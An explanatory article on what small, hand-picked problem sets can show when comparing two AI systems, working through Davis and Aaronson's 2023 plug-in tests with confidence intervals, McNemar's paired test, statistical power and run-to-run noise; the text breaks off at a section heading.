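# What small, unsystematic problem sets can and cannot show about which of two AI systems is more capable

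## What is a small, unsystematic problem set, and what is it used to claim?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes answers to written requests. To find out which of two models is more capable, people usually give both the same problems and count the correct answers. The problems may come from a benchmark, which is a published collection, often of hundreds or thousands of items, with a fixed scoring method. Quite often, though, one or two people write or pick a few dozen problems by hand. They might report that one model got 24 right and the other 17, and readers tend to conclude that the first model is more capable. Whether the scores justify that conclusion depends partly on chance, which has a large effect when there are only a few dozen problems, and partly on how the problems were chosen.

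### Terms

Such a test measures a *system*: a language model together with its tools, instructions and settings. The tools can matter as much as the model. In August 2023 Kumar and Kats (2023), in *ChatGPT-4 with Code Interpreter can be used to solve introductory college-level ... problems*, gave OpenAI's model GPT-4 an exercise on the force between two charged spheres. They ran it ten times with the model alone and ten times with Code Interpreter, which let the model write and run Python programs. The model was right once on its own and all ten times with the tool. The same holds for tests of current models. First Proof is a project in which mathematicians give AI systems unpublished problems from their own research. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three "harnesses", programs by academic teams that call publicly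 available models. They concluded that a harness can improve on the mathematics of the model inside it, at a substantial price, so a harness's score does not measure the model alone.

A *problem set* is the collection of problems given to both systems. It is meant to be a sample of the *target population*, which is all the problems that a claim covers. For the claim that one system is "better at college physics", the target population is all college physics problems, and it is unclear which problems count.

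A problem set is *unsystematic* if nobody drew it from a defined population by a stated rule. For example, one problem from 2023 asks how much time an airliner would save between New York and Tel Aviv if it could fly straight through a tunnel in the earth. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *Testing GPT-4 with math plugins* that he wrote it while flying that route. On another day he would have written a different problem, and no other researcher could repeat the procedure that produced this one.

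In a *paired comparison*, both systems answer the same problems, and the evaluator compares their answers to each problem instead of comparing only the totals. On the tunnel problem in *“Motivated” Numerical Science Problems* (Aaronson and Davis, 2023), one system answered 49 minutes, close enough to the paper's figure of 52. The other calculated that the straight line was slightly longer than the surface route and concluded that the tunnel would save no time. A problem that exactly one of the two systems solves, like this one, is called *discordant*, and only discordant problems show a difference between the systems.

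### Small is one fault, unsystematic another

The result from a small problem set depends partly on chance, because another few problems of the same kind might have given a different result. An unsystematic set may over-represent some kinds of problem and under-represent others, and nobody has measured which.

Suppose a system would solve 60% of all college physics problems but only 40% of the problems a particular author tends to write, because he favors three-dimensional geometry. Its score on 32 of his problems will fall within about 9 percentage points of 40% roughly two times in three. On 3,200 of his problems, it will fall within about 0.9 points equally often, but the scores will still center on 40% rather than 60%. Let *p* be the success rate over the target population, *q* the rate over problems such as the author writes, and *n* the number of problems. The score differs from *p*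 by (*q* − *p*), the bias from the author's choice of problems, plus a chance error of typical size √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*). Only the chance error shrinks as *n* grows. The bias cancels in a comparison of two systems if it lowers both scores equally, but geometry may well lower one score more than the other.

Official guidance also treats the number of items in a problem set separately from their diversity. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) was written for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union. It links the number of items to statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference, and the diversity of items to how broad the conclusions can be.

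Large collections are often unsystematic too. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, found that 12.3% took their items only from conveniently available data and another 27.0% did so in part. Only 7.0% relied on random sampling alone. A small set can also be systematic. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tested models on mathematical conjectures sampled at random from a collection built from recent papers. Ten conjectures drawn this way would make a very noisy test, but no one would have handpicked them. First Proof falls in between. Its organisers chose ten problems from those offered by invited mathematicians, using published criteria that included balance across fields and levels of perceived difficulty, but they did not sample at random.

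### The 105 problems of Davis and Aaronson

*Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (Davis and Aaronson, 2023) documents a small, unsystematic comparison unusually well. In the summer of 2023, Davis and Aaronson tested GPT-4 with two plug-ins, add-ons that let the model call outside software. The plug-ins were Code Interpreter and Wolfram Alpha, an online service that does mathematical computations and looks up scientific and general facts. The model wrote a program for Code Interpreter or a query for Wolfram Alpha, received the result and then wrote its answer.

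Aaronson calls the work an "adversarial collaboration". He was on leave at OpenAI and excited about language models, while Ernest Davis of New York University had often doubted the company's claims. They wrote original high-school and college-level problems, with answers, before any testing, and neither had used GPT-4 with the plug-ins. Davis wrote two of the three groups of problems. His 32 "Arbitrary Numerical" problems combine elementary science with rather tedious calculation. His 53 "Calculation-Free" problems have answers such as yes or no, one of several options, or an ordering, and a person who knew the relevant facts could solve them without pencil and paper. Aaronson's 20 "Motivated Numerical" problems are ones that someone might raise in conversation, including the airliner's tunnel.

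Davis and Aaronson originally set out to test the Wolfram Alpha plug-in. They had nearly finished the first two groups of problems when they learned, on 9 July, that OpenAI had released the Code Interpreter plug-in three days earlier, so they ran the same problems on it. They opened a new chat for each problem, except for twelve questions about the clockwise order of cities. They reworded a few ambiguous problems and dropped one problem after running it, because its correct answer turned out to be an open question in coding theory. The scores include fractions because some answers earned partial credit.

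| Group | Problems | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary Numerical | 32 | 8.25 | 10 |
| Calculation-Free | 53 | 30.7 | 34.2 |
| Motivated Numerical | 20 | 14.3 | 13.8 |

Random guessing would earn about 22.6 points on the Calculation-Free group, so the systems beat guessing by roughly 8 and 12 points, which is less than their raw scores suggest. Code Interpreter led on both of Davis's groups, and Wolfram Alpha led on Aaronson's. A paired test is needed to tell whether any of these leads is larger than chance would produce.

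Both systems correctly calculated the probability that a point chosen at random in a 100-dimensional box, with sides 100 units long, lies less than 1 unit from the boundary. The point is at least 1 unit from the boundary only if all 100 of its coordinates are between 1 and 99. Each coordinate has a 0.98 probability of falling in that range, so the answer is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 0.87. But both systems wrongly answered no when asked whether Joe could be right that he and Beth each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan and 100 miles from each other. He could be, because the lake is long and they may live near different stretches of its shore.

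Davis and Aaronson called their collection "quite unsystematic and arbitrary, as well as small", and said it did not allow broad conclusions about either system or about how the two compared. Even if one system had solved every problem and the other had failed abjectly, they wrote, that would hardly justify ranking the first above the second in general, let alone saying that the first "understands" the subject and the second does not. They considered the absolute scores "meaningless in themselves" because nobody could replicate the choice of problems.

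Almost the same system can score very well or poorly depending on the problem set. GPT-4 with Code Interpreter earned 10 of 32 on Davis's Arbitrary Numerical problems. That same summer, Kumar and Kats ran nearly the same system about ten times on each of 13 electromagnetism and mathematics exercises from a course at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and the most common answer was correct for all 13. Taking the most common answer removes occasional errors, so the procedures differ. But single attempts at those 13 exercises still succeeded about 82% of the time on average, against 31% on Davis's problems.

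Both plug-in systems are now obsolete, since OpenAI stopped supporting plug-ins in April 2024. In *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, Davis (2024) found that a newer model did far better on the same 105 problems. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports that by May 2026 an OpenAI model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known open problem in geometry. The 2023 scores are not evidence of what present systems can do, but they remain useful because every problem and item score is public, so anyone can redo the analysis.

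### Why people go on using such sets

Good problems take effort to produce, and harder ones take more. In *First Proof*, which covers the project's first batch, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) estimate that a typical mathematician might come up with and settle only a few suitable questions a year. They considered the batch's ten questions too few to count as a benchmark. Grading also takes effort. For the second batch, the organisers recruited 30 expert referees to judge 39 solutions.

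Another reason to use a small set is that its problems can be fresh. If test problems or their answers are in a system's training data, which evaluators call *contamination*, a correct answer may come from memory. A problem that someone wrote last week largely avoids this, although a textbook may contain a similar one. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes the ideal problem for testing at the research frontier as one whose solution is unpublished but privately known, and calls that combination rare. A problem is no longer fresh once its author publishes the solution.

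Finally, one person can read everything that two systems write about a hundred problems, which nobody does for ten thousand. Reading the answers reveals details that a score hides. For example, one of Davis's problems has an infinite answer. Aaronson describes how GPT-4 set up the correct integral and sent it to Wolfram Alpha, then mistook the infinite result for a malfunction and tried again several times. The 0.75 points that Davis and Aaronson gave this attempt don't show what went wrong.

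### Six claims from one score sheet

People use the same scores to support claims of different breadth. The table lists these claims from narrowest to broadest, using Code Interpreter's lead on the Arbitrary Numerical problems as an example. Each claim requires what the right-hand column lists for it, plus everything the narrower claims require.

| What the claim is about | Example | What else must hold |
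|---|---|---|
| These answers | Code Interpreter's answers earned 10 points, Wolfram Alpha's 8.25 | The answer key and the grading are right |
| These problems, run again | Code Interpreter would lead on the same 32 problems next time | The lead is larger than the variation between attempts |
| Problems of this kind | It would lead on the next 32 that Davis writes | The lead does not hang on a few lucky items |
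| A field | It is better at school and college science | The problems represent the field |
| General capability | It is the more capable system | Performance in this field goes with performance elsewhere |
| Understanding | It understands physics and the other does not | Correct answers come from understanding and wrong ones from its lack |

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider population of similar questions. Using results on particular problems to make a claim about problems of that kind means inferring generalized accuracy from benchmark accuracy. Two systems may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy (NIST's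 summary, *New Report*, 2026).

The broader inferences depend less on statistics. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, observes that one record of successes fits several descriptions. A system that does well on legal questions with the relevant text supplied may be good at legal reasoning, or only at questions with the text supplied. The two descriptions imply the same results on the test but different results in a law office where the text isn't supplied, and adding similar items may never show which is right. So nobody can call a problem set good or bad without first naming the claim it is meant to support. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) draws on a tradition in educational testing that treats validity as a property of the interpretation of a score, not of the test, and notes that more general interpretations need more evidence.

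People move from one row to another without saying so. Davis and Aaronson were confident that either plug-in made GPT-4 significantly stronger on the kinds of problem they had tried, though they admitted that they had run few tests on GPT-4 alone. On his blog, Aaronson graded GPT-4 as a B or B+ student in mathematics, physics "and any other STEM field", though the problems included hardly any biology and no engineering course. Journalists did much the same with First Proof's second batch. The organisers reported that for seven of the ten problems, at least one of four systems had received a passing grade. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gave AI in general a school grade based on those ten problems, and a news story in Nature concluded that the models had fallen short of the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians.

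## Could chance alone explain the difference between two scores?

Suppose the problems in a set are a fair random sample of the target population. Even then, scores on a few dozen problems depend a lot on luck. Davis and Aaronson's problems were not such a sample, so chance is only part of the error in their comparison. Assuming a random sample also makes a statistical test meaningful. If a claim covered only the problems in the set, the gap between the two scores would be a fixed quantity and no test would be needed, as Kotawala notes in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026).

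### How far can one score be from the true rate?

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) calls the target population a "question universe". A system's true success rate is its average score over that universe, and the *standard error* of its measured score is the typical size of the chance error. If a system solves a share *p̂* of *n* problems, the standard error is about √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*). GPT-4 with Code Interpreter solved 10 of the 32 Arbitrary Numerical problems, or 31%, so its standard error is √(0.3125 × 0.6875/32) ≈ 0.082, or about 8 percentage points.

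Evaluators usually rely on the central limit theorem to turn a standard error into a range. The theorem implies that the averages of large random samples follow a bell-shaped normal distribution, in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard errors of the center. The usual 95% *confidence interval* therefore runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. If someone drew many sets of problems and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. Code Interpreter's interval is 15% to 47%. GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha scored 26%, with an interval of 11% to 40%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many problems, because *n* is under a square root.

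### Why the usual interval fails on small sets

The normal approximation can be very inaccurate when there are few problems. If a system would solve 10% of the problems in the population and is given 30 of them, it will solve one or none about 18% of the time. If it solves one, the usual 95% interval runs from −3% to 9.8%, which includes impossible values and leaves out the true rate. If it solves none, the interval has no width and contains only 0%. The interval also misses the true rate on the rare samples where the system does unusually well, so overall it contains the true rate only about 81% of the time.

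There are two reasons for this. A normal distribution is symmetrical, while scores near zero can vary much further upward than downward. The formula also estimates the standard error from the score itself, so an unluckily low score makes the standard error too small.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the failure on simulated data, for which they knew the true success rates. They drew 100 of these rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 score sheets at each of four lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 problems), 80,000 in total, and they repeated this process five times. They then calculated how often each type of interval contained the true rate, which statisticians call the interval's *coverage*.

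The usual 95% intervals contained the true rate too rarely, only 92.5% of the time even with 100 problems. The bootstrap, a popular alternative, also did poorly. It resamples the observed results thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the resampled scores. Two other methods produced intervals that contained the true rate about as often as they should, even on the smallest sets, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend both.

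One is the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. Instead of using one standard error estimated from the score, it tries out every possible true rate *p* and calculates the standard error that *p* would imply. It keeps each *p* for which the observed score is within 1.96 of those standard errors:

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For 10 correct answers out of 32, the smallest *p* that passes is 18% and the largest is 49%.

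The other method, which is Bayesian, starts by treating all success rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible and then updates on the results. This gives a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + the number of successes and 1 + the number of failures, here Beta(11, 23). Cutting off 2.5% at each end leaves 18% to 49% again. A third method, the "exact" Clopper–Pearson interval, gives 16% to 50%. This method is guaranteed to produce intervals that contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, but Bowyer and colleagues consider them wider than necessary.

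Anthropic's guidance recommends using the central limit theorem, but it is written for benchmarks with hundreds or thousands of questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the theorem works at that size. They chose not to give a minimum number of problems, because it depends on the context. For a middling score like Code Interpreter's, the better methods move the ends of the interval by only two or three percentage points. They matter more for scores near 0% or 100%. With only 32 problems, the interval will be wide whichever formula is used.

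### Only the discordant problems count

The intervals for the two plug-in systems overlap for most of their length. Arawjo (2026) points out in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that overlapping intervals don't show whether two systems differ. Each interval allows for the set having happened to be easy or hard. When both systems answer the same problems, much of that luck affects them equally and cancels out when their scores are compared. Anthropic found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of leading models on popular benchmarks, so strong models tend to fail the same questions.

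A paired test takes advantage of this. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the standard one is McNemar's test, from 1947. The 32 Arbitrary Numerical problems show how it works. If only full credit counts as solving a problem, Davis and Aaronson recorded these results:

| | Wolfram Alpha solved it | Wolfram Alpha did not |
|---|---|---|
| Code Interpreter solved it | 5 | 5 |
| Code Interpreter did not | 1 | 21 |

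Both systems solved five problems and both failed 21. Of the other six, Code Interpreter alone solved five and Wolfram Alpha alone solved one.

If the systems are equally good at problems of this kind, each discordant problem is like a fair coin toss. Six tosses have 2⁶ = 64 equally likely outcomes. Six of these have five heads and one has six, so the chance of at least five heads is 7/64. A split of five to one in Wolfram Alpha's favor would have been just as surprising, so the exact test also counts the seven outcomes with at least five tails, for a total of 14/64, or 0.22.

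This number is the *p-value*, the probability of a split at least this lopsided if the systems are equally good, not the probability that they are equally good. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05. With six discordant problems, two equally good systems would produce a split of five to one or wider more than a fifth of the time, so chance could easily explain Code Interpreter's lead.

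The lead also depends on how the grader treats partial credit. Wolfram Alpha earned 0.75 points on each of three problems where Code Interpreter earned nothing. One was the problem with an infinite answer. On another, Wolfram Alpha returned the correct distance in meters, but GPT-4 had still not converted it to astronomical units after eight calls. On the third, GPT-4 had the right expression for a tiny probability, but Wolfram Alpha couldn't simplify it. A grader who counts these three as solved gets a split of five to four from the same answers, with a p-value of 1.

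The same test can be run on the other two groups. The Calculation-Free row leaves out the seven sorting problems, most of which have fractional scores.

| Group and grading | Code Interpreter alone | Wolfram Alpha alone | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary Numerical, full credit only | 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Arbitrary Numerical, partial credit counts | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Calculation-Free, without sorting | 9 | 7 | 0.80 |
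| Motivated Numerical, full credit only | 1 | 3 | 0.63 |
| Motivated Numerical, partial credit counts | 4 | 3 | 1 |

None of the leads is close to statistically significant. On Aaronson's Motivated Numerical problems, which system is ahead depends on the grading rule. The p-value for the Calculation-Free problems is approximate because the coin-toss test assumes independent problems, and many of these are near-copies of each other.

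With so few discordant problems, the result can be significant only if one system wins all of them. A split of five to zero has an exact p-value of 2/32, or 0.063, which is just above the threshold. Six to zero gives 2/64, or 0.031. A comparison with five or fewer discordant problems therefore cannot produce a significant result by this test, however many problems the set contains.

### Which methods work for 15 to 100 problems?

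The exact test is rather strict on small sets. With six coin tosses, only a clean sweep is significant, and two equal systems produce one 3.1% of the time. The test therefore gives fewer false alarms than the 5% the evaluator was willing to accept, but it also misses more real differences. A common remedy is the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. It lowers the p-value for five to one from 0.22 to 0.125, and for five to nothing from 0.063 to 0.031. The normal approximation gives 0.10 for five to one. Code Interpreter's lead isn't significant under any of the three, but a sweep of five would be significant under the mid-p version and not under the exact test.

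Arawjo ran many simulations to find out which methods to use in this range, and built the results into evalstats, a free program that picks a method automatically. Some of the simulated scores came from artificial distributions, including ones with many zeros, and others were small random samples from the results of large benchmarks. Arawjo compared the methods' coverage, false alarms, power and worst-case performance. For right-or-wrong answers on 15 to 100 items, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for one score, McNemar's mid-p test for comparing two systems and the Bonett–Price interval for the gap between them.

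The Bonett–Price interval adds one imaginary discordant problem to each side before calculating the gap and its standard error. For the five-to-one split in 32 problems, the interval runs from a 4-point advantage for Wolfram Alpha to a 28-point advantage for Code Interpreter. It is more informative than the p-value because it shows how large a difference is compatible with the results.

Arawjo agrees with Bowyer and colleagues on using the Wilson interval and avoiding the bootstrap. In Arawjo's simulations of paired right-or-wrong data, no bootstrap interval reached its stated coverage, even with 100 items. They disagree about the best interval for the difference between two systems' scores on the same items. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that estimates how strongly the two systems' results are correlated, and found that every non-Bayesian method they tried fell well short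 on small sets. Arawjo found that the Bonett–Price interval, which they had not tried, did better than their method in the worst cases and controlled false alarms better. It is also simple enough to calculate by hand.

Evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo chose that number partly for convenience, wanting a cutoff below which the program would offer no guarantees. He describes the choice as "loosely informed" by the simulations, where limiting false alarms without losing power was hardest at 15 items. Also, a method the program uses to correct scores from AI judges works poorly with very few human labels. So there is no sudden change between 14 and 15 problems, but a simple count supports a minimum somewhere around there. If a third of the problems are discordant, 15 problems produce about five discordant ones, which is too few for the exact test to ever find a significant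 difference.

### How large a gap can a small set detect?

Researchers often aim for a *power* of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. For a paired comparison, Kotawala gives the number of problems this takes as

*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / gap²

Here *σ*² is the variance of the paired difference, or how much the gap between the two systems varies from problem to problem. The 1.96 is the significance threshold, the minimum number of standard errors the observed gap must be from zero. Because the observed gap varies around the true one, it would fall short of this threshold half the time if the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors. For the observed gap to exceed the threshold 80% of the time, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger.

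For right-or-wrong answers, the difference on each problem is 1, −1 or 0, and the variance is the share of discordant problems minus the square of the gap. On the three groups of Davis and Aaronson's problems, it ranges from about 0.17 to 0.35, depending on the group and the grading. With a variance of 0.3, the formula gives:

| Number of problems | Smallest gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|
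| 15 | 40 points |
| 30 | 28 points |
| 100 | 15 points |
| 235 | 10 points |
| 940 | 5 points |
| 23,500 | 1 point |

A set of 30 problems can therefore reliably distinguish a system that solves 70% of a population of problems from one that solves 42%, but not from one that solves 60%. The formula slightly overstates what small sets can detect, because it relies on the normal approximation. With 30 problems and a true gap of 28 points, the exact McNemar test would give a significant result only about two times in three.

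The formula does work on larger sets. Kotawala took three pairs of models from a public leaderboard, calculated how many questions each comparison needed, and drew 1,000 random samples of that size from the real results. McNemar's test detected the gap in about 80% of the samples, as intended. Several standard calculators are designed for two separate groups, though, and a user who tries to correct their output for pairing may end up with half the right number. For two systems that solve 65% and 60% of problems, with a correlation of 0.3 between their results, this mistake gives 515 problems when the comparison needs 1,028.

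Even a large benchmark can be too small to distinguish two systems if they are close enough. Kotawala compared neighboring pairs in the ranking of the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions. For four of the nine pairs, the benchmark was too small to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. A few dozen handwritten problems cannot reliably rank systems this similar.

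Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With 30 problems, the exact test requires a lead of at least six problems, or 20 points, for significance. If one system is really 5 points better than another, it will occasionally get such a lead by luck, and the evaluator will then report a gap at least four times the true one. Someone who tries many small comparisons and publishes only the significant ones will mostly publish exaggerated gaps.

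### A non-significant difference is not a tie

The 32 problems were consistent with a real advantage for Code Interpreter but were too few to establish it. A p-value of 0.22 does not show that the two plug-ins were equally good. The interval from −4 to 28 points includes zero, but also differences that would matter a great deal to anyone choosing between them. If Davis had written another 32 problems and the results had been the same, the split would have been ten to two, with a p-value of 0.039.

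Davis and Aaronson wrote that neither plug-in seemed "decisively superior overall" and that each could solve problems the other couldn't, but they added that their tests were too small to settle the matter. That is a fair reading of the numbers. Showing that the systems are about equal would require much more evidence, because the whole interval for the gap would have to be close to zero. With a variance of 0.3, it takes about 460 problems to get an interval of plus or minus 5 points, even if the two scores are identical.

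### A current example with 92 items

Researchers still draw conclusions from tests of this size, sometimes because the items take so much work to produce. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge research proposals in AI safety. Ten experienced researchers scored 135 model-written proposals on a five-point scale, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. These scores yielded 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher who felt strongly confident had rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other. A model has to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred, so guessing would score 50%.

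The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. Its standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/92), or about 5 points, and the Wilson interval runs from just under 50% to 69%, so Fable 5 might be a fairly good judge of proposals or barely better than guessing. Baig and colleagues accurately describe it as "narrowly above chance". Picking the preferred proposal in 55 of 92 pairs would give a two-sided p-value of 0.08 against guessing, and picking it in 56 would give 0.048. Their score is an average over two versions of the instructions and both orders of presentation, which makes each judgment steadier but adds no new pairs. Some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs, so the 92 pairs contain less information than 92 unrelated ones would.

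Another reason to be cautious about the top score is that it was the highest of 19. If 19 models guessed independently, there would be a 38% chance of at least one scoring above the range that contains 95% of guessers. Real models make similar choices on the same pairs, so this figure is only a rough guide, but the highest of many scores is partly due to luck. The problem is worse for comparisons between models, because 19 models allow 171 of them. With a variance of 0.3, a test of 92 pairs can reliably detect only gaps of about 16 points or more, and the best and worst models were only about 19 points apart. Baig and colleagues therefore warn that it's hard to draw conclusions about how the models compare.

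The evidence that Fable 5 is worse than human experts is stronger. Baig and colleagues estimate, based on 85 of the pairs, that experienced researchers would agree with the benchmark's labels 77% of the time. The Wilson interval for that figure is 67% to 85%, which slightly overlaps the model's. The overlap is misleading here, because the 17-point gap is about 2.5 times its standard error, even without any benefit from pairing. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

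Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer. Whether that lead of about 11 pairs is significant depends on how many choices changed in each direction, which can be checked with the pair-by-pair results but not with the two scores alone. If the extra reasoning turned 18 wrong choices right and 7 right choices wrong, the exact p-value is 0.043. If it was 19 and 8, the lead is the same but the p-value is 0.052.

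With 92 pairs, guessing produces scores between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, so the lowest of the 19 scores, about 41%, is no evidence of bad judgment. A score well below 40% would be much more interesting than one of 50%, because a model that can't distinguish good proposals from bad ones should be right about half the time. To do reliably worse, it would have to pick the proposals that the researchers disliked more often than the ones they liked.

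## What besides ability can change a score?

A system may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, so a lead depends partly on which attempts the tester happened to see. It also depends on the instructions, the tools, the grading and whether either system was trained on the problems.

### Run-to-run noise

A language model writes its answer in small pieces and usually picks each piece at random from the likely continuations. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. An early difference can lead to a different method and a different answer. GPT-4 without tools solved Kumar and Kats's exercise on charged spheres in one of ten attempts. A tester who tried it only once would probably have recorded a failure, but could have recorded a success.

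Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score into two parts. Let *pᵢ* be the probability that a system solves problem *i* on one attempt. If answers are simply right or wrong, the variance of a single result is

variance of *pᵢ* across problems + average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)

Problems differ in difficulty, so another equally good set would have given another score. This is *problem-sampling noise*, and its variance, *D*, is the variance across problems of *pᵢ*, the system's chance of solving problem *i*. The system can also answer the same problem differently on each attempt. This is *run-to-run noise*, and its variance, *R*, is the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). With *n* problems and *k* attempts at each, the standard error of the score is √((*D* + *R*/*k*)/*n*). Adding problems therefore reduces both kinds of noise, while adding attempts reduces only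 run-to-run noise.

Suppose system A solves each problem half the time, while system B always solves half of the problems and never the other half. On 30 problems with one attempt each, both scores have a standard error of 9.1 points. If the tester averages ten attempts per problem, A's standard error falls to 2.9 points, but B's stays at 9.1 because B gets the same result on a given problem every time.

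When two systems are compared on the same problems, the effect of shared difficulty cancels out, but the randomness of their separate attempts adds up. Two systems like B that solve the same problems will tie on any set, so it doesn't matter which problems the tester picked. Two systems like A are equally good but will disagree on about half of the problems, and the gap between their scores has a standard error of 12.9 points.

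In paired comparisons, which compare two models problem by problem, run-to-run noise usually adds more to the standard error than problem sampling does. Wang found this across many benchmarks and model pairs at the commonly used temperatures of 0.7 to 1. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the problem-sampling part of the standard error was typically less than half the run-to-run part. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models that solve about half of them must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison of single attempts. Either pairing the results or averaging over repeated attempts lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

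If the paired difference on a set of 30 problems has a variance of 0.3, with 0.2 from the attempts and 0.1 from the problems, a comparison with one attempt per problem has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 28 points. Ten attempts per problem lower the detectable gap to 18 points, about the same as adding 45 new problems with one attempt each. Unlimited attempts would lower it only to 16 points.

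McNemar's test allows for both kinds of noise when each system makes one attempt per problem, so the p-values for Davis and Aaronson's problems remain valid. With several attempts per problem, the tester should treat the difference between the two systems' success rates on each problem as one data point. Ten attempts at each of 30 problems therefore give 30 data points, not 300.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran each of 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems. Treating a model's 495 results as independent gave uncertainty intervals about half as wide as they should be for a claim about new problems. For a claim about the same 99 problems, the intervals were about twice as wide as necessary, because the difficulty of those problems is fixed.

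Zhou and colleagues also found that repetition helped little. Even unlimited attempts would narrow the interval for a typical model's score by only 14%, and by 23% at most. This is compatible with Wang's result because Zhou's figures are for single scores, where differences in problem difficulty don't cancel, and Zhou used a low temperature of 0.3. About 80% of the problems had the same result on all five attempts. Even in paired comparisons using all five attempts, Zhou and colleagues couldn't separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbors in the ranking.

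### How large is run-to-run noise on small sets?

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine fairly small models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. Two of the tests were mathematics exams with 30 and 40 problems, so one problem was worth 3.3 and 2.5 percentage points respectively. The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between runs.

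The top of that range is hard to explain because, if attempts are independent, the standard deviation on 30 problems can't be above √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, though an estimate from 20 runs could come out somewhat higher. The largest figures may be differences between the best and worst runs. Even 5 points is large compared with the improvements of a few points that researchers report. Hochlehnert and colleagues looked at several published methods for improving one small model and found that the gains on the 30-problem exam were all within the range of the original model's runs. They recommend at least ten runs on sets of this size.

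Measurements from 2026 mostly show less noise, but still enough to matter. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether models can operate particle physics software, ran ten systems five times on 28 tasks. The number of tasks a system passed had an average standard deviation of 0.94, and no system's best and worst runs differed by more than three tasks. The difference between two such systems would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 tasks, so a lead of one or two tasks might disappear on a rerun. *GateTruth* (2026) ran each Anthropic model three times on 60 chip-design tasks. The standard deviations were 1.9 points for Opus, 2.5 for Sonnet and 0.7 for Haiku, though three runs give only a rough estimate.

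An agent works through a task in many steps, so repeated attempts have more opportunities to diverge. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. A system's score varied by 2.2 to 6 points depending on which run they picked. Attempts often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies. Standard deviations stayed above 1.5 points even at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness. On 30 tasks of the same kind, a standard deviation of 1.5 points would grow to about 6.

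The noise in one system's score is a poor guide to the noise in another's. *When Elo Lies* (2026) gave models the same programming contests three times and converted the results into the ratings that human contestants receive. MiniMax-M2 got 1832, 1503 and 1483, while Kimi K2 stayed between 1919 and 1948. Scores on large benchmarks show much less of this variation. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on Arabic-language models, ran each benchmark three times, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point.

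Run-to-run noise favors neither system as long as both get the same number of attempts and every attempt counts. Counting only the best attempt favors the more erratic system. Suppose one system solves each problem 40% of the time and another always solves the same half of them. On single attempts, the first averages 40% and the second 50%. With the best of three attempts at each problem, the first averages 78% and the second still gets 50%. *AutoLab* (2026), a test of long research and engineering tasks, found this kind of inflation among 11 leading models. A tester can introduce it by accident, for example by pressing "regenerate" only when a favorite system fails.

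Two or three attempts per problem are enough for a rough estimate of the noise. Davis and Aaronson ran most problems only once, so we can't tell which of the differences between the two systems' results would have appeared again on a second run. They also asked all twelve questions about the clockwise order of cities in one chat per system. Code Interpreter got nine right and Wolfram Alpha got five, while guessing would get six on average. That lead of four is larger than Code Interpreter's entire lead of 3.5 points on the Calculation-Free problems. An approach that GPT-4 took early in a chat may have affected every later answer, so a new chat could have changed many of the twelve results at once.

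### Instructions and tools

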